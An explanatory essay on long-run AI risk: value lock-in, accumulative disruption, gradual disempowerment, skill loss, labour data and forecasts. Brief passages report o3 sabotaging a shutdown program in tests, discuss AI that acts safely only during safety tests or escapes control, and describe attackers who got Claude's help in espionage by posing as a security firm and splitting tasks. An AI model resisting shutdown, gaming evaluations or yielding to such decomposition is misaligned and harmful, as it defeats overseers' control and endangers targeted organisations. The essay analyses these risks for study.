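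A regime would not need all this technology at the start. It might be secure for only ten years at first, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of losing power in each period. It would have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or 10,230 years, because each period is twice as long as the one before. If the chance of losing power also halved each time, the regime would have an 81% chance of never losing it. These figures are invented, but they show that a regime could last extremely long without being perfectly secure.

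MacAskill expects the variance in how good the long-run future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

MacAskill's argument depends on AI keeping its assigned goals for centuries, even as it is copied, retrained and put in situations its makers never imagined. This would require solving much of the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, although an AI that escaped control might entrench its own goals. Evidence that AI systems' goals keep drifting despite careful checks would count against the argument. So would a long period in which several rival countries had equally capable AI and none could secure its position.

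The fall of every past empire is weak evidence against the argument that AI could make a ruler's values permanent, because all of those empires fell while rulers died, children rebelled and rivals attacked. History supports one part of the argument, that powerful people try to make their values permanent. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

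### Can evidence count against "AI is different"?

Critics complain that people who fear AI dismiss every reassuring comparison by saying that AI will be different. They say that it is unlike past inventions, which did not kill everyone, that it will be cleverer than the rebellious people societies have controlled for thousands of years, and that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way round any shortage of computer chips that would slow it down. Nobody has observed such a system, so no observation can prove these claims wrong. This may be why well-informed people who know the same facts put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 1% to 50%.

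The critics add that arguments of this kind have a poor record. Historians with full archives still disagree about how much the cotton gin prolonged slavery, so a long chain of reasoning about a machine nobody has built deserves even less confidence.

The usual reply is that past cases can't answer some questions. Electricity did not replace lawyers, but nobody had reason to think it could, whereas AI already does some of their work. When no past case involved the mechanism in question, people have to reason about it directly, however unreliable that is. The complaint that a view is hard to refute also applies to the view that AI is normal technology, if no breakthrough should make anyone doubt it.

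The claim that AI is different can be tested once somebody says what the difference is and what should follow from it. For example, developers can copy a trained AI system in minutes, while training an engineer takes years. A shortage of skilled people should therefore delay AI less than it delayed electricity. If businesses still take forty years to benefit, this difference did not matter much. Another proposed difference is that AI may pursue goals its makers did not choose. If so, researchers should find signs of this in systems too weak to do much damage, and people should worry less if careful tests find fewer signs as systems become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, though they regard it as an engineering problem.

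A difference between AI and a past event is a good reason to reject the comparison only if it affects what caused the past outcome. Governments ended most CFC production because independent scientists could measure the gases and companies could not prevent them from doing so. Many differences between AI and refrigerants do not affect whether outsiders can measure the danger. But if AI systems could recognise a safety test and behave well only while it lasted, outsiders could no longer measure the danger, and the success with CFCs would be a much less useful precedent.

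## Whether accumulated disruption from AI could itself become a catastrophe

An AI system that behaved well only during safety tests could be dangerous on its own. Some researchers worry more about the combined damage from many ordinary AI systems, none of which could cause a catastrophe alone.

If accumulated disruption can itself become a catastrophe, lost jobs, fraud and weakened institutions could be its early stages, and a society might pass the point of no return while each new harm still looked manageable. Societies have passed such points before, on a smaller scale. Early farming populations grew so slowly that nobody would have noticed when they became too large to return to foraging.

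### From many small harms to a collapse

Kasirzadeh describes the accumulative pathway in four steps:

1. Different AI systems cause local harm, such as a wave of fraud or a faulty trading program.
2. Each harm spreads to whatever depends on the damaged system. It reaches only part of society, whereas a hostile superintelligence might reach nearly everything.
3. Harms from different sources make each other worse. For example, people who have often seen faked videos may ignore a genuine emergency warning.
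4. Society becomes less able to repair the damage, until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

The fourth step matters most. Suppose a society has a strength of 100 and loses 10 points to a shock every year. If it can regain up to 12 points a year, it can continue indefinitely. But if the most it can regain falls by one point each year, from 12 in the first year until it can regain none, it recovers fully for only three years. Its strength is down to 72 after ten years and runs out in the eighteenth, even though every shock was the same size.

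These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a good record of recovering from small shocks is only limited reassurance. Supporters of the argument therefore need to show that AI damages a society's ability to recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the pathway with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a universal basic income. Fake material is everywhere, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly.

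In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario shows how a severe shock could become a global disaster, but gives little reason why nobody could ever rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere.

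The COVID-19 pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but not that it lasts. World output passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021, and international connections helped the recovery because scientists shared the virus's genome early and companies shipped vaccines abroad. The argument that disruption from AI could accumulate into a catastrophe is therefore more convincing than the argument that it could accumulate into an existential one. Kasirzadeh also allows for the weaker claim.

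### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how permanent loss could occur without a collapse or an AI rebellion. It starts from the observation that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people.

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight in its army. Even a dictator has to keep enough of them healthy, trained and willing, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things people want. Kulveit and colleagues think this everyday dependence on people may influence institutions more than elections and boycotts do, though those are more visible.

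AI could weaken people's influence over companies and governments without anyone intending it. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that kept slower and more expensive people in charge. As wages fell, governments would collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from workers. They could also automate much of the police and army, partly to keep up with rival countries. Governments would then have less reason to educate people or listen to them.

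Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of an elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. This tendency has exceptions. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, though it already had strong institutions and its people kept paying taxes.

Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would protect living standards, but it would also make people dependent on the state just when the state needed them less. People living on government payments could not threaten to strike as workers can, because they would have no work to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that fixing the economy in this way would make people rely more on politics, which AI would be weakening at the same time.

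The early stages might look like success. People could be richer than ever while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would come later, if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving some people unable to afford necessities. Wages might rise at first. In one simplified model, they grow while some tasks still need people, then collapse before AI can do everything. Handloom weavers' wages followed a similar pattern when machines took over spinning several decades before weaving.

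Votes may matter more than the argument implies. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But in those countries, most officials, soldiers and taxpayers are still people. Nobody knows whether votes alone would be enough, because no government has ever been able to manage without its population.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster with little opposition. They rely on reinforcing feedback, which makes a change larger, as when a rumour about a bank causes withdrawals that weaken it. He thinks they neglect balancing feedback, which counteracts a change, as when rising unemployment leads voters to elect a government that protects jobs.

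Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who later attacked threshing machines. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to handle AI differently, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

People might even change course before advanced AI arrives. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people react strongly enough to the expected arrival of advanced AI to redirect its development. If a warning about AI is widely believed, people's reactions could then prevent the predicted outcome.

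Past recoveries support much of this criticism. British towns built sewers and governments banned CFCs because people noticed a problem and organised to fix it. But Jedlička somewhat overstates how passive people are in Kasirzadeh's account, which includes riots and citizens whose resistance to surveillance provokes more of it. Kasirzadeh also expects partial recoveries along the way, and acknowledges that researchers do not yet know when balancing feedback would fail. In her account conflict mostly adds to the damage, whereas Jedlička thinks it could also help correct the problem.

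Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger reply: resistance requires bargaining power. The Hollywood writers' strike worked because studios needed writers. If AI could write equally good scripts, a strike would save the studios money instead of putting pressure on them. They also suggest that AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew.

Resistance to new machines has had mixed results. The Luddites failed to stop the machines from spreading, and the British government sent troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm labourers had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that their riots slowed the return of threshing machines, even though the courts punished the rioters harshly.

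In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will most likely be a "hot mess" of many problems rather than a single event. But he argues that a democracy would have to respond if AI caused most voters economic pain.

Barak's argument depends on democracy surviving, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power. His critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Resistance would have the best chance while employers still needed workers and governments still needed human soldiers.

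### A model of lost skills

People might also become unable to take back control because they had forgotten how to do the work. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this with two quantities that change over time. H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. AI capability, K, stays fixed.

Skill changes according to

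dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, at a speed set by α. It includes the factor 1 − D because people learn only from tasks they still do themselves. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing and when they are close to mastery. The small number ε, set at 0.01, allows a beginner to learn something. The second term represents forgetting, at a speed set by β.

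Delegation changes according to

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People delegate more to AI when it is better than they are and when other people delegate to it. γ sets the strength of the first effect and δ the strength of the second. Delegation reduces people's skill, which widens AI's lead and encourages more delegation.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people following these rules, with some random variation and occasional AI failures. Their average skill at the end fell steeply once AI's capability passed about 0.85:

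| AI capability (K) | Final human skill (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

They call this a paradox because better AI leaves people less capable. They argue that a calculator causes no such collapse because it replaces only one narrow skill.

Recovery is difficult near zero skill because learning in the model depends on existing skill. With α = 0.05 and no delegation, someone at H = 0.5 gains about 0.013 per unit of time, about 25 times as much as the 0.0005 gained by someone at zero. An unskilled person also has the strongest reason to keep using AI.

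Park and colleagues overstate how long recovery would take. They say that going from zero to half skill (0.5) without AI would take about 2,000 units of time, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Solving their equation gives only about 92 units, because learning speeds up as skill returns. If skills fade at β = 0.05 under full delegation, falling from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 78 units, so recovery would take only slightly longer than the loss.

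In the model, people stay trapped because they do not stop delegating to AI. This could happen in practice if any company that switched off its AI lost its customers. Even so, a society could use books, teachers and foreign experts to relearn lost skills. The United States took years to relearn how to make a forgotten warhead material, but it succeeded.

The threshold also depends largely on the assumptions. In the equations alone, full skill remains stable until K reaches 1. The figure of about 0.85 comes from the simulation and ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 under different settings. Park and colleagues estimate K by comparing AI with human experts on four exams and benchmarks, which would put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and later models higher. Those values are above 0.85, so either a collapse has already begun or exam scores are a poor measure of K.

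The data cannot settle this. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in four fields from a single result in each, so the model was bound to fit. For airline pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill. In a larger test, they used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet access as a proxy for delegation. The model fitted these scores well, but the test covered only the equation for skill, and scores may have fallen for other reasons, including the pandemic. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is hypothetical and that nobody has observed it.

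There is better evidence that unused skills can fade. In one cited study, 19 experienced doctors used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths during colonoscopies. When they then worked without it, their detection rate was 21% lower than before they started using it. Regular practice may prevent such losses. In the simulation, reserving a fifth of tasks for people raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31.

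### Jobs and pay up to December 2026

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

The clearest effect so far is on young people in jobs that AI can partly do, such as programming and customer service. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 16% relative to occupations less exposed to AI, after allowing for changes at each firm.

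The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses data up to June and a somewhat different comparison. It finds that 19% fewer young people are working in exposed occupations than would be if employment there had kept pace. Experienced workers show no such gap, and pay has hardly changed. Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues therefore describe the gap as an early indicator and don't claim that AI caused all of it.

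*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even when it counted those who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. Both studies could be right, because graduates who cannot become programmers may take other work, as many young women did after telephone exchanges became automatic.

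The pattern is similar in France. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

Layoff figures are harder to interpret. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 75,321 job cuts that American employers announced in November, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same data. AI's ability to replace workers cannot have grown that much in a month, so the numbers depend heavily on when a few large companies announce their plans and what reasons they give.

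From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, about a fifth of all announced cuts and less than 0.1% of American jobs. Total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

Workers report more job losses to AI than employers announce. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 9% said AI had helped them get promoted or advance. If 3% of the whole workforce had lost a job to AI, that would be about 5 million people, more than twenty times the 214,218 cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Workers may wrongly blame AI, and many employers never announce cuts publicly. Neither figure includes people who were never hired.

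Labour's share of income in the US is low, but AI is not the main reason. Workers received 53.8% of the value that nonfarm businesses produced in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. The share was above 60% around 2000, and most of the fall came before ChatGPT's release.

Many economists think the effects could be much larger. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes its warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The statement mentions both large-scale job losses and big gains in living standards, and calls for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.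 Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, compared the situation to "driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026). The statement shows widespread concern among economists, but it does not forecast a catastrophe.

### A cyberattack carried out mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made only a handful of important decisions in each attack.

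The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm, and divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Outsiders have had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account, and some security researchers complained that it gave few technical details.

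The attack resembles the first step of Kasirzadeh's pathway. It caused local harm, and the victims and the company could respond. Anthropic could stop it because the attackers were using a service it controlled. It could not have stopped them if they had run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

### Which signs would point to lasting harm

We would expect most of these findings early in any major transition, whether or not it led to catastrophe, so they are weak evidence about whether AI will cause one. The table pairs each finding with an observation that would be more worrying.

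| Seen so far | Would point towards lasting harm |
|---|---|
| Fewer young people get jobs in exposed occupations | Later cohorts do no better, even after they have had time to choose other careers |
| Employers attribute some layoffs to AI | Strikes stop working in many industries because AI can replace the strikers |
| Labour's share of income is low | It keeps falling, and governments cannot tax the owners of AI |
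| Doctors detect less without AI | Hospitals cannot treat patients safely when their AI fails |
| Attackers misuse an AI service, and its owner cuts them off | Nobody can stop a dangerous system, or nobody dares to because too much depends on it |

No single sign in the second column would be conclusive. Unions, for example, have lost power before without democracy collapsing. Several signs together would be stronger evidence, particularly if voters had demanded a remedy and governments had been unable to provide one.

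The last sign covers two problems. One is an AI system that resists being switched off. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown program in 79 of 100 test runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. These were artificial tests, and people could still turn off the computers. The other problem is dependence, which can arise even if every system obeys. A government could in theory switch off the AI that runs its payments and power grid, but it would be reluctant to if that left millions of people without money or heating.

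Researchers could measure dependence on AI directly by having hospitals, banks and government offices work without it for a day and recording what failed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including the share of major company decisions made by AI, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of national income that goes to AI rather than to workers or other capital. Governments could start collecting these figures while they are still low, so that later changes are easier to recognise.

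### Forecasts of disruption, catastrophe and extinction

Economists disagree about whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 economists in June 2026, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked about catastrophe and extinction separately in a tournament in 2022. The participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They debated the questions for several months. These are the median estimates for outcomes caused by AI by 2100:

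| Outcome | Definition | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | 0.4% | 3% |

Both groups thought extinction several times less likely than catastrophe. On these estimates, humanity would survive most AI catastrophes, although each would kill hundreds of millions of people.

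These forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the low estimates somewhat, but people who misjudged the speed of progress could still be right about its dangers. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

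In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who were much more worried about disruption than about extinction. For example, 86% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, and 71% about it worsening economic inequality. Their median probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%.

The question's wording made a large difference. Other researchers, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people failing to control AI, gave a higher median of 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so these figures are rough impressions rather than careful calculations.

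None of these questions isolates the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The tournament defined catastrophe by deaths, so it would not count a world in which everyone was well fed but nobody could ever again influence the government. The survey might count such a world because it combined disempowerment with extinction, but its answers would not show how many researchers had that outcome in mind.
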